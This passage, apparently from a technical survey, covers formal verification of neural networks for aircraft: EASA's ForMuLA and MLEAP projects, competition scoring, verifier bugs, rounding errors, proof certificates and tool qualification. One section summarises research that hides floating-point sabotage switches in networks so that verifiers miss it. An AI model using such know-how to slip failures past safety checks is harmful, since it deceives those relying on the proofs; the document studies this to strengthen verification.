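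*Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on all the images a moving camera could take in a realistic three-dimensional scene made of many small, blurred blobs of colour. The method can handle scenes with more than 100,000 blobs, but the bounds become loose when it is uncertain which of two blobs is in front.

Proofs of this kind also need agreed ranges for the parameters. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for vision-based landing, notes that earlier work typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describes its operational design domain in detail. Unless a developer states how far the camera can move or turn during an approach, nobody can tell what share of landings a proof for 10 centimetres or one degree covers.

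## What did Europe's aviation regulator find when it tried formal methods on real components?

EASA has explored formal methods for neural networks in two research projects. In ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), the agency and Collins Aerospace concentrated on a single network and published their report in April 2023. Three European organisations worked on MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) for EASA for two years, until May 2024, and formal methods were only one part of that project.

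### A network that estimates when a bearing will wear out

The ForMuLA network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. With a good estimate, maintenance crews can replace bearings based on their condition instead of on a fixed schedule. Crews waste a good bearing if the estimate is too low and leave a worn one in service if it is too high.

The network reads a *time window*, a series of measurements from several sensors at successive moments. Such estimators may also take the flight phase, mission and environment as inputs. Kirov and Rollini published the estimator as a test problem for verification tools in *Benchmark* (2024). It is a convolutional network, so some layers apply the same small set of weights at every position along the input. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues,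 2022) lists three versions with different window sizes and between 5,500 and 28,000 units, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network.

### Writing down what a sensible estimate looks like

Sensor readings are noisy, and a little noise should not move the estimate by hundreds of hours. Collins calls this requirement *stability*. If f(x) is the estimate for a recorded window x, a stability property has the form

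|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ whose readings differ from those in x by at most δ.

This is local robustness for a network that returns a number instead of a label. Documents differ in what they mean by "robustness". *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins engineer, reserves the word for inputs near the boundary of the ODD, and uses "generalisation" for inputs inside the ODD that lie between training examples. The competition files use "robustness" for what Cofer calls stability. Readers therefore need to see the developer's formula to know what a claim that a network "is robust" means.

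Another requirement is that the estimated life should not get longer if a damage indicator climbs more steeply, because bearing damage does not reverse. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, specify that "monotonic" refers to how an indicator's values develop over the window, not to how the estimate relates to a single reading.

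An invented estimator shows that a network can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Let g be the growth of one damage indicator over the window, and let the estimate in hours be

R = 200 − 50·ReLU(g) + 80·ReLU(g − 1).

For g between 0 and 1, each extra 0.1 of growth lowers the estimate by 5 hours. Above 1, the second unit switches on and each extra 0.1 raises it by 3 hours. The estimator is stable, because noise that changes g by up to 0.1 never moves the estimate by more than 5 hours. But a bearing with g = 1 gets 150 hours, while one with g = 1.5, which is deteriorating faster, gets 165. A network could easily learn this kind of error if few bearings in the training data deteriorated that fast. The error would affect the bearings closest to failure.

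Once someone has settled the form of a property, generating more examples of it takes little work. The Collins benchmark includes a script that picks random windows from the test data and writes a stability or trend property around each. The engineer still has to choose δ and ε without help from the network or the verifier, which requires knowing how noisy the sensors are and how large an error the maintenance plan can tolerate. The range properties also require an expert to decide what remaining life is plausible.

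### From all possible windows to the recorded ones

The stability requirement, taken literally, applies to every window the network could receive. Checking this requires two copies of the network in the verifier, each with 400 to 800 inputs. Kirov and colleagues avoided that by replacing the global property with local ones, each centred on a window from the test data.

This makes the query much easier. With x fixed, f(x) is a number, say 155 hours. If ε is 15, the verifier only has to look for an x′ with an estimate above 170 or below 140. The query needs only one copy of the network, most inputs can stay constant, and linear constraints describe the rest.

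The drawback is that nobody has checked the windows between the test points. Suppose that no bearing in the invented estimator's test data has g above 0.9, and that each local trend property lets g rise by up to 0.2 from its recorded value. At g = 0.9 the estimate is 155 hours, and it stays below that up to g = 1.1, where it is 153. The property holds there and around every other test point, so a verifier would prove all of the local properties even though the global one is false. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave to future work both the evidence that the reduction is sound in practice and a mathematical limit on how much it can miss.

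They ran the checks in two steps, first *abstract interpretation*, the family of methods that includes interval arithmetic, and then falsification by simulation. The steps are fast and together settle more queries than either would alone, but they can leave some undecided. For the invented estimator with g between 0.7 and 1.1, interval arithmetic bounds the estimate between 145 and 173 hours, while the true range is 150 to 165. The permitted band is 140 to 170, so the bound is too loose for a proof, and simulation cannot find a counterexample because none exists. Someone would have to split the range of g or use a complete verifier.

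### Results, and the limit on size

EASA's summary of the partnership, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, states that formal methods can be used to assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, and that the bearing network provided concrete evidence of this. The project also used statistical methods, mainly to check the quality of the data. EASA deliberately recommended no particular tool, and named the tools' scalability and applicability as the main obstacle. It concluded that more research is needed before the tools can handle models with many inputs.

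When Collins entered the bearing networks in the competition in 2022, only five of the eleven participating teams listed them among the problems their tools would attempt, which gives some idea of what "applicability" meant at the time. One of the five tools, CGDTest, can find counterexamples but cannot prove that a property holds. Marabou, which Collins used for other work, was not among the five.

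Tools have improved since then. In the 2025 round, α,β-CROWN answered all 62 queries about these networks, which makes EASA's complaint seem out of date for this component. But the queries are fairly easy. Müller and colleagues put the number of inputs that vary at between 2 and 200, depending on the query, and the stability queries change at most 16 readings, which leaves a verifier few cases to split. A query about a fault that disturbed every sensor at once would be much harder. The 62 answers also cover only 62 small regions of a space with hundreds of dimensions.

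How much the result matters for safety depends on how the estimate is used. The ForMuLA estimator serves maintenance on the ground, where a crew has time to inspect a bearing and overrule the network. Collins writes in its description of the benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues reprint for the 2026 round, that the same function could also inform pilots about the health of components during flight. The proofs would still hold for that use if the network and its inputs stayed the same, but the consequences of an error and the evidence an authority demands would change. ForMuLA was a research partnership, not an approval, so it does not show that EASA would approve a flight-critical network based on such proofs.

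Collins also had a stake in a favourable outcome. Cofer lists "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals. This is a reason to read the general conclusions with some care, but not to doubt a proof, which anyone with the network file can repeat.

### A collision avoidance network that did not turn away

Collins engineers and a Boeing colleague also used Marabou to examine a component much closer to flight control, a Boeing network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. In one result Cofer shows, the network always turns away from an intruder, as it should, when its own aircraft and the intruder are flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. In another, it fails to turn away when an intruder is approaching and the two aircraft are at the minimum distance.

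The second finding is more useful to a developer because it describes a situation that a pilot would recognise, at the moment when the network is needed. The fault is harder to repair than in networks that imitate a table, because Boeing trained this network by reinforcement learning and there is no list of correct manoeuvres to consult. The developer can add more encounters of this type to the training, or change the reward, and then verify the network again. Cofer's slide leaves open how to use such results to improve the training.

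In a related demonstration, the engineers added a conventional backup planner so that they did not have to rely on the network being right. The planner and the network each produced an avoidance plan, and separate software predicted the paths of both aircraft under each plan and chose between them. The team also tested this system with a deliberately defective network. With this kind of design, engineers have to prove less about the network but more about the software that chooses the plan.

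Cofer sorts possible uses of machine learning in aircraft by how complex the network is and how serious a failure would be. He concludes that formal methods can help first with simple networks, such as those for fuel measurement and ACAS Xu, where engineers may be able to show the absence of unintended behaviour. Machine learning is not strictly necessary in these cases, though, because alternatives exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. Neural networks have the most to offer in vision, but vision networks are also the hardest to verify because they are huge and their requirements are difficult to write. The meagre results Durand and colleagues obtained on a runway network in 2026 suggest that vision is still the hardest case.

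For the near term, he proposes starting with two cases. For functions whose failure would have only minor effects, he would treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For more critical functions, he would allow only networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum, and would require a justification that no unintended behaviour remains. The justification could be a formal proof, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. He thinks complex networks cannot yet meet that requirement. The bearing estimator does not fit either case well, because its sensor inputs are well defined but there are hundreds of them.

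### MLEAP and the three harder cases

MLEAP aimed to find practical ways of meeting EASA's learning assurance objectives. EASA put its budget at about €1.46 million. Numalis' *MLEAP project* (2024) describes how the partners divided the work. The French metrology laboratory LNE studied whether data sets are representative, Airbus Protect studied how well models generalise to new data, and the software company Numalis studied robustness. Numalis sells formal analysis software for AI, so it knew the tools well and had a commercial interest in their acceptance.

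MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report, describes three applications:

| Application | What the network does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control speech | Transcribes controllers' spoken instructions | At most 10% of words wrong, despite noise, accents and fast speech |
| Visual inspection | Finds lightning strikes and dents on aircraft in service | 95% accuracy |
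| Drone collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Reproduces the advisory tables | A complete match with the tables |

The targets indicate how well each case suits a verifier. Requiring a complete match covers every entry, so it translates directly into a property. A developer can check the entries themselves by running the network on each one, so the verifier is useful for the inputs between them.

A word error rate is an average over many recordings, so no single recording can violate it. To use a verifier, someone would have to replace the target with a different requirement, for instance that a given amount of background noise never changes the transcript of a given instruction. The new requirement might well be better for safety, because an error rate counts every word equally, while for a controller, mistaking "left" for "right" is much worse than missing a "good morning".

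The inspection target has the same problem, and a benchmark from the car industry shows what could replace it. The Chinese carmaker Changan entered networks in the 2022 competition that mark which pixels of a photograph belong to a car. According to Müller and colleagues, more than 1,314 of the 1,457 pixels must remain correct when every input value may change by up to 1/255 or 3/255 of its range. This requirement is clear enough for a verifier to check, but it allows up to 142 wrong pixels, so a network for aircraft damage could satisfy it and still miss a dent that covers 30 pixels. The images are also only 31 by 47 pixels, and Changan drew its 16 test cases only from images on which the networks were at least 98.8% correct.

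Size would be an obstacle even with a perfect property. One way around it is to verify a few parameters of a disturbance instead of all the pixels. The developers of the verifier VeriNet did this in the same competition to check whether smooth changes in brightness across a picture could alter its label. They described the changes with 16 numbers and added a layer in front of the network that turns these numbers into an altered image, so the verifier had 16 inputs instead of 3,072. An inspection system could use the same method for uneven lighting in a hangar, though each new kind of disturbance needs its own layer and proof.

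The MLEAP Consortium considers robustness to changes in pixels, objects, whole scenes and sequences of events. It also includes rare combinations of conditions, inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD) and deliberate attacks. Most formal tools for images work at the pixel level, so even a tool that scaled perfectly would cover only part of this list.

If a developer takes ForMuLA's shortcut and proves properties only around test points, the value of the proofs depends on whether those points represent what the aircraft will encounter. In MLEAP, LNE and its partners identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative. They then tested methods for measuring completeness and representativeness, first on small practice sets and later on the three applications. None of the methods could isolate even some of the factors. For numerical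 tables and images, the methods gave indications that an expert then had to interpret, and for speech they gave nothing helpful.

The consortium recommends working in two steps. Before training, the developer uses the ODD to determine what data to collect. After training, the developer uses the model's behaviour to find where the data fell short and adjusts the data set. Counterexamples can help with the second step. In the invented bearing estimator, a verifier that searched beyond the test points would return a window with g above 1, and the developer would know to look for records of bearings that deteriorated quickly.

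## Can the answer of a verification tool be trusted?

A developer can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but no single run can confirm the answer "holds", and a false "holds" looks just like a true one. Yet a developer would base a safety claim on "holds". If a tool misses a failing input during retraining, the developer loses one training example, but the same miss in the final check can let a network with that failure go into service.

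The organisers of VNN-COMP face this problem every year because nobody knows the right answer to most queries in advance. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues accept "violated" if the tool supplies a valid counterexample, and otherwise treat "holds" as correct. A false "holds" is therefore not penalised unless another tool finds a counterexample. A wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a right one gains, so guessing "holds" without a proof still raises a tool's expected score if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time.

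### Errors in the tool and in the query

In the 2023 round, Marabou reported that it had proved every query in a set about vision transformers. No tool had found a counterexample to any of them, so nothing contradicted these results. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), they later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues built a test that doesn't depend on a second tool. They trained 26 small networks to contain a total of 206 known failures that attacks could not find. One part of the training loss pushed a network to misclassify a chosen input, but only until the wrong label led by 0.01, because a bigger lead made the failure easier to find. The other part rewarded the correct label on the altered inputs that attacks had found in the last 300 passes. The team then ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 restarts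 of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every failure those attacks found.

Three verifiers wrongly reported having proved that some of the remaining failures did not exist. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made this error on two networks with average pooling, and the 2023 version of Marabou made it on three networks of other types. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not make it on any of the networks they could handle.

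An average pooling layer replaces each block of neighbouring values with its average. The blocks can lie side by side or overlap. For the values 0, 1, 1, 0 and blocks of two, side-by-side blocks give the averages 0.5 and 0.5, while overlapping blocks give 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The library auto_LiRPA treated all blocks as side by side and gave no warning when a network arranged them differently. For such networks it computed bounds for the wrong function, and in this example it would have missed the average of 1. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use the library, so a developer who checked one against the other could have found full agreement despite the bug. The library's developers have since fixed it. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

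In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) instead built queries for which the property is known to hold. They too found an implementation bug in popular verifiers, along with several numerical tolerance problems.

The competition's count of wrong answers is harder to interpret, because it includes "violated" answers without a valid counterexample. In the 2026 regular track, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers and 2,637 right ones from NeuralSAT, 58 wrong answers from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 wrong answers. PyRAT had none, and neither did Vibecheck, which came second overall. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", which usually means a language model wrote the code from prompts. The absence of wrong answers is fair evidence that Vibecheck was correct on these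 queries, but little evidence that it would be correct on queries where no other tool could have exposed a mistake.

A bug-free verifier can still prove the wrong statement. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that engineers had to negate the property by hand in the first version of VNN-LIB, a language for writing verification queries. For a robustness property with ten labels, a counterexample is an input for which at least one of the nine wrong labels scores higher than the correct one, so the negated property must join nine conditions with "or". If the engineer writes "and" instead, the tool looks for an input on which all nine wrong labels score higher at once. Such inputs are rarer, so the tool may answer "holds" for a network that is not robust. The query for a small image can run to a couple of thousand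 lines, which makes the mistake easy to overlook.

ONNX, the usual file format for networks, is also incompletely specified. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence, without a mathematical definition, so two programs could interpret the same file differently. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, and a working group has started work on an ONNX profile for safety-related systems.

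### The network in the proof and the network on the computer

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers. But a computer rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of significant binary digits, 24 in the common 32-bit floating-point format and 53 in the 64-bit format.

The toy network with two inputs shows how this can break a proof. The smallest repair set both of the network's weights to 0.98, and a short calculation proved that the output never exceeds the limit of 0.98. But 0.98 has no exact binary form. In the 64-bit format the nearest number is slightly smaller, so the requirement still holds. In the 32-bit format the nearest number is about 0.98000002. The input (1, 0) produces exactly that output, so the network that runs violates the requirement even though the proof is correct.

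Such a tiny excess does no harm by itself, but it makes even counterexamples hard to judge. A checking program that also stores the limit in 32 bits would find the output equal to the limit and reject the counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so they scored the round twice. In one scoring, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on their own computer with no tolerance, and they counted 5 wrong answers from NeuralSAT and none from PyRAT. In the other, they allowed a deviation of one millionth and so accepted more counterexamples. These contradicted more "holds" answers, and the counts rose to 17 and 2.

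For 2026, Ladner and colleagues fixed the software versions for the check and dropped all tolerance on the inputs. Input tolerance enlarges the input set, and "violated" can be correct for the larger set even when "holds" is correct for the original. A tool still earns points for a counterexample whose output breaks the requirement only with a tolerance of 0.0001, but that counterexample no longer counts against tools that answered "holds". A developer has an easier task than the organisers because only one computer matters. Running each counterexample through the inference model on the target hardware shows whether the failure occurs there.

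Many embedded computers store weights as small integers to save memory and energy. Converting weights to this form is called *quantisation*. Suppose the toy network's weights have to be multiples of 1/64. Then 0.98 rounds to 63/64, or about 0.984, and the original failure returns. With multiples of 1/128, it rounds to 125/128, or about 0.977, and the requirement holds again. With the cruder repair, which lowered both weights to 0.9, the requirement holds after either conversion. A repair that changes the network as little as possible leaves it right at the limit, where later rounding can make it fail again. Repairing and verifying against a slightly stricter limit than the real one is therefore safer.

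The order of additions can also change the result. The 32-bit format can represent 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but not 2²⁴ + 1. As a result, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together. The order can also vary from run to run.

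### How to hide a failure from a verifier

An attacker can also exploit rounding errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to a trained network that refuted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The switch is a single unit that adds fixed numbers. In the simplest version, it computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Depending on the result, other units they added either change the predicted labels or leave them alone. The network labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

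Three more switches depend on the order of additions. The one that is hardest for verifiers adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it. Computed from left to right, the result is 512. If 2²⁴ is added first, rounding removes every added 1 and the result is 0, which activates the sabotage.

The team ran the order-dependent networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images. They also gave all the sabotaged networks to ten verifier set-ups, including several of β-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN:

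| Hidden switch | Where the sabotage occurred | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | In the targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The network with the easiest order switch mislabelled nearly every image when the same library ran it on a graphics processor one image at a time, but it worked normally on batches of ten. A developer who tested it in batches and deployed it on single images would have missed the sabotage. The hardest switch never activated in practice, but Szász and colleagues argue that a sound verifier should still detect it, because nobody can list every order that a complex environment might use.

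Ordinary training is unlikely to put a weight of 2²⁴ next to a weight of 1, so these results do not suggest that proofs about honestly trained networks are often false. For such networks, rounding mainly matters when the output comes very close to the limit. The attacks matter more to a company that buys a network from a supplier, because a proof does not rule out this kind of tampering.

### Bounds that include the rounding

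A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic in this sense. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds also contain the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of additions as the deployed network. If the order is unknown or varies, there is no such guarantee. Simple rules, such as adding the numbers in decreasing order, do not always produce the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

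It is easier to find a looser bound that works for any order. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a sum in 32-bit arithmetic to roughly

(number of terms − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of the terms' absolute values).

For a thousand terms whose absolute values add up to 10, the limit on the rounding error is about 0.0006. A developer could calculate such limits through every layer of the network and prove that the requirement holds with a margin at least as large as the resulting limit. For the hardest of the sabotaged units, the limit is about 1,000, well above the unit's normal output of 512, so a verifier that used it could not rule out the sabotage and would not answer "holds". The limits grow from layer to layer, so the method suits small networks better than large ones.

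Another approach is to verify the program instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) writes the network as a C program and verifies it as software. ONNX files lack the implementation details this requires. A proof about the C program covers its rounding steps, but it applies to the code that runs only if the compiler keeps the order of operations.

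Quantised networks avoid part of the problem. Integer addition is exact in any order as long as no intermediate result becomes too large to store. Rounding occurs only where the program scales a result back down, and a *bit-exact* verifier reproduces those steps. If the program divides a sum s by 64 and rounds down to q, for example, the constraint is

64q ≤ s < 64(q + 1), with q a whole number.

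SMT and mixed-integer solvers can handle such constraints, but the search is harder because each rounding step adds an integer variable with many possible values, whereas a ReLU adds only a choice between on and off. Szász and colleagues still mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers, as a promising route to proofs that hold in deployment.

A quantised network also has a finite number of possible inputs. If each of ACAS Xu's five inputs had 8 bits, there would be about 10¹² combinations, few enough to run this small network on all of them. An exhaustive test using the deployed network's own arithmetic would then replace the proof. With 16 bits per input, there would be about 10²⁴ combinations, far too many to test.

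### Proofs that a small program can check

A second verifier can catch a coding mistake in the first, but verifiers often share libraries and assumptions, so both can be wrong in the same way. All ten set-ups missed the same two sabotaged networks. Some researchers therefore have the verifier produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

The toy network shows what such a proof contains. With both weights at 1, the requirement y ≤ 1.2 holds. In the case where both units are on, a counterexample would have to satisfy y > 1.2, x₁ ≤ 1 and three equations:

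y = h₁ + h₂, h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

Adding the three equations gives y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1 and contradicts y > 1.2. The proof for this case consists of three multipliers, one for each equation, all equal to 1. *Farkas' lemma*, a theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of constraints like this has no solution. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may have taken a long search.

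Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this to Marabou. The verifier outputs a tree of cases, and the checker works through it as follows:

1. Confirm that the constraints at the root match the query.
2. At each split, confirm that the branches cover both states of a unit, on and off.
3. Confirm that every bound derived from a ReLU follows from a fixed list of permitted rules. One such rule is that ReLU(z) is never smaller than z, so an upper limit on the first is also an upper limit on the second.
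4. At the end of each branch, apply the multipliers and confirm the contradiction.

They tested the method on four properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of the 180 queries, and its proofs contained 1.46 million final cases. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, or about one in 19,000, and fully accepted the proofs for 97 of the 113 queries (86%). They then gave the 77 rejected cases to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds each that they contained no counterexample. Marabou's answers were therefore right, although parts of its proofs were faulty. This suggests using a fast verifier for most cases and a slower, more precise solver for the few that fail the check.

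The overhead comes partly from storage. Marabou must keep two lists of multipliers for every variable, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, with an entry for each equation. For an ACAS Xu network, that is several hundred thousand numbers at any moment. A less visible slowdown arises because the team had to switch off parts of Marabou that make it faster but could not yet produce proofs. One component, which simplifies the query before the search starts, stayed on although the proofs do not cover it, so a bug there could still lead to a false "holds".

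The first checker was a C++ program that itself used floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, replaced it with one written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that any set of multipliers it accepts rules out a solution. They also proved several facts about how it handles the tree of cases, but have not yet proved the whole program correct. The new checker is more reliable than the C++ version but handles large proofs less well.

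*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a certificate format that any solver could use, with the multipliers written as fractions to avoid rounding. It also proves that a contradiction never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers, where d is the dimension of the problem, so the files stay small. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring such certificates from every tool in the competition.

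A checked proof protects against bugs in the search, and exact arithmetic protects against rounding errors in the verifier. Neither helps if the query contains "and" where it should contain "or", or if the target computer calculates differently from the network in the proof. *TorchLean* (2026) tries to reduce this second problem by defining the network once, in the proof language Lean, and using that definition both to run the network and to check proofs about it. The fast routines that do the heavy calculation are still unverified.

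### What aviation demands of a tool

Aviation has a procedure for deciding how much evidence a tool needs. Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, describes what they have to do at each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the assurance level of the aircraft software:

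| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could fail to detect an error, and the developer also uses its result to drop or reduce other verification or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

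At TQL-5, the developer specifies what the tool must do in the project and shows by tests that it does so in the environment where the team will use it. How its makers wrote the tool doesn't matter. TQL-4 also requires evidence from the tool's development, such as detailed requirements and tests against them, which research groups rarely produce. TQL-1 requires nearly as much effort as level A aircraft software.

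A verifier that only automates a robustness check falls under criterion 3. If the developer uses the proof to justify running fewer flight simulations or leaving out a backup planner, criterion 2 applies. This raises the tool's required qualification level only for software at levels A and B, where EASA initially planned to accept no networks trained by supervised learning. For the less critical functions that EASA was ready to consider, TQL-5 would be enough under either criterion.

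Planted failures are a natural test at TQL-5 because they directly measure whether the tool fails to detect errors. But they must cover the kinds of layer in the project's network. The pooling bug affected only two of the 26 networks in SoundnessBench, so a test without pooling layers would have missed it. The tests must also use the same version of the tool as the project, because research tools change often.

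A counterexample generator that only adds training data should not need qualification at all. One could object that its output influences the weights, and the weights fly, which sounds like criterion 1. But the generator doesn't write the weights. The training program does, and the developer verifies the resulting network afterwards in any case. A useless counterexample wastes some training time, and a missed one leaves the network as it was. DO-178C was not written with training data in mind, so this is an interpretation, and it depends on two conditions:

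- Someone must check the new labels as carefully as the rest of the training data. If the generator supplies the labels and nobody checks them, it has automated a verification step, so criterion 3 would apply at least.
- The developer must not claim any credit for the fact that the generator eventually found nothing more. If the last "holds" of a retraining loop becomes part of the evidence, the same program is now a verification tool and needs TQL-5 or TQL-4.

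A repair tool that directly calculates new weights meets criterion 1. It can avoid qualification at TQL-1 to TQL-4 only if the developer fully verifies the repaired network by other means.

Proof checkers could make qualification much easier. DO-178C requires qualification only for tools whose output nobody verifies, so a developer who checks every proof would have to qualify the checker, which is small and rarely changes, but not the verifier. The verifier could then be any tool that produces proofs in the right format, even one written by a language model, provided that the proof covers everything from the original query onwards.

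## What does a failing input, a repair or a proof show about safety?

Even a correct answer from a qualified tool concerns only one property of one network. A developer who wants to use it in a safety argument has to know how far it reaches:

| Result | Strongest claim it supports | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed counterexample | The network can fail in service | The input cannot occur, the requirement is too strict, or the inference model gets this input right |
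| Counterexample removed by retraining | The new network gets this one input right | The corrected label was wrong, or conversion to the inference model brings the failure back |
| Proof over a region | No input in the region breaks the property | The "holds" was false, the query was wrong, or the target computer calculates differently |
| Timeout | None, except for any pieces of the region that the tool finished | For those pieces, the same as for any proof |
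| Search that found nothing | After random tests, failures are probably rarer than some limit; after an attack, no claim | The tests did not resemble real use, or the developer had used them to tune the network |

If an engineer sets a separate range for each input, the ranges can easily allow impossible combinations. For example, ranges for altitude and speed may together allow an airliner cruising at 40,000 feet and 100 knots. If the verifier returns such a case, the engineer should add a constraint that excludes it and run the query again. Dismissing the counterexample without rerunning the query is risky, because most verifiers stop at the first failure they find and there may also be a realistic one.

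Repairing a counterexample, however much work it takes, is weak evidence that a network is safe, because other failing inputs may remain. In the two-input toy network, fixing the failure at (1, 0) left another at (1, 1). Once the verifier returns "holds" for the retrained network, the list of repaired failures adds nothing to the proof.

Developers often have a mixture of proofs, counterexamples and timeouts to report. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) reports such results as a lower and an upper bound. Suppose a developer checks robustness around 1,000 test images, and the verifier proves 620 cases, an attack finds counterexamples in 180, and the other 200 time out. The true share of robust cases is then at least 62%, the share proved, and at most 82%, the share in which the attack failed. Reporting only the 82% would count all 200 timeouts as robust.

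### How little local proofs cover

A local robustness proof covers a box around one input. Suppose that every input runs from 0 to 1 and that each box has sides of 0.1, so each value may change by 0.05 in either direction. Ten boxes fit along each side of the space, so the number needed to fill it is

- 10⁵, or 100,000, for five inputs,
- 10⁷⁸⁴ for 784 inputs.

At one second per proof, checking the 100,000 boxes for a network like ACAS Xu would take about 28 hours. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, has 784 inputs. Even using larger boxes, with sides of 0.5, would require 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many to check.

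But volume may be the wrong measure. Nearly all of those boxes contain only noise that no camera would record, so proofs around a few thousand real digits might cover most of what the network will encounter. One can test this by taking digits not used in the proofs and counting how many fall inside a proved box.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. In one of its examples, changing each pixel of a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 can make the network read it as an 8. No proof around that image can therefore extend as far as 0.2, but the test image that has it as its closest training image is much further away. Moving a pen stroke by one pixel is enough to produce such a distance, as with the shifted white stripe.

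So the appeal to real inputs fails for this kind of image and this measure of distance. It is more promising when the input is a few sensor readings, although boxes can fit badly there too. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) shows that the ACAS Xu inputs that lead to "weak left" form an irregular shape, so boxes around a few reference points leave much of it uncovered.

### Larger regions, and what they cost

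One way to get larger regions is to start from groups of inputs. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe DeepSafe, which sorts the data into clusters whose members share a label. A verifier then finds how far from each cluster's centre the network's label stays the same. Grese and Pasareanu expect these regions to be larger than those around single inputs, because each comes from many similar examples.

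A developer can also prove that a network never makes a particular error, rather than that its output never changes. This weaker property may hold over a much larger region of inputs. Grese and Pasareanu give the example of a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. Proving that "fast" never becomes "slow" rules out the worst error but still allows "fast" to become "medium".

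Geng and colleagues define regions by what happens inside the network. For each digit, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on all the training images of that digit and count how often each unit is on.
2. List the units that are on for at least a chosen share of the images, such as 99%, and those that are off for at least that share. Ignore the others.
3. Ask a verifier to prove that every input that matches both lists gets the label of that digit.

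Lowering the share puts more units on the lists, so fewer inputs match. Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 test images:

| Share required in step 2 | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

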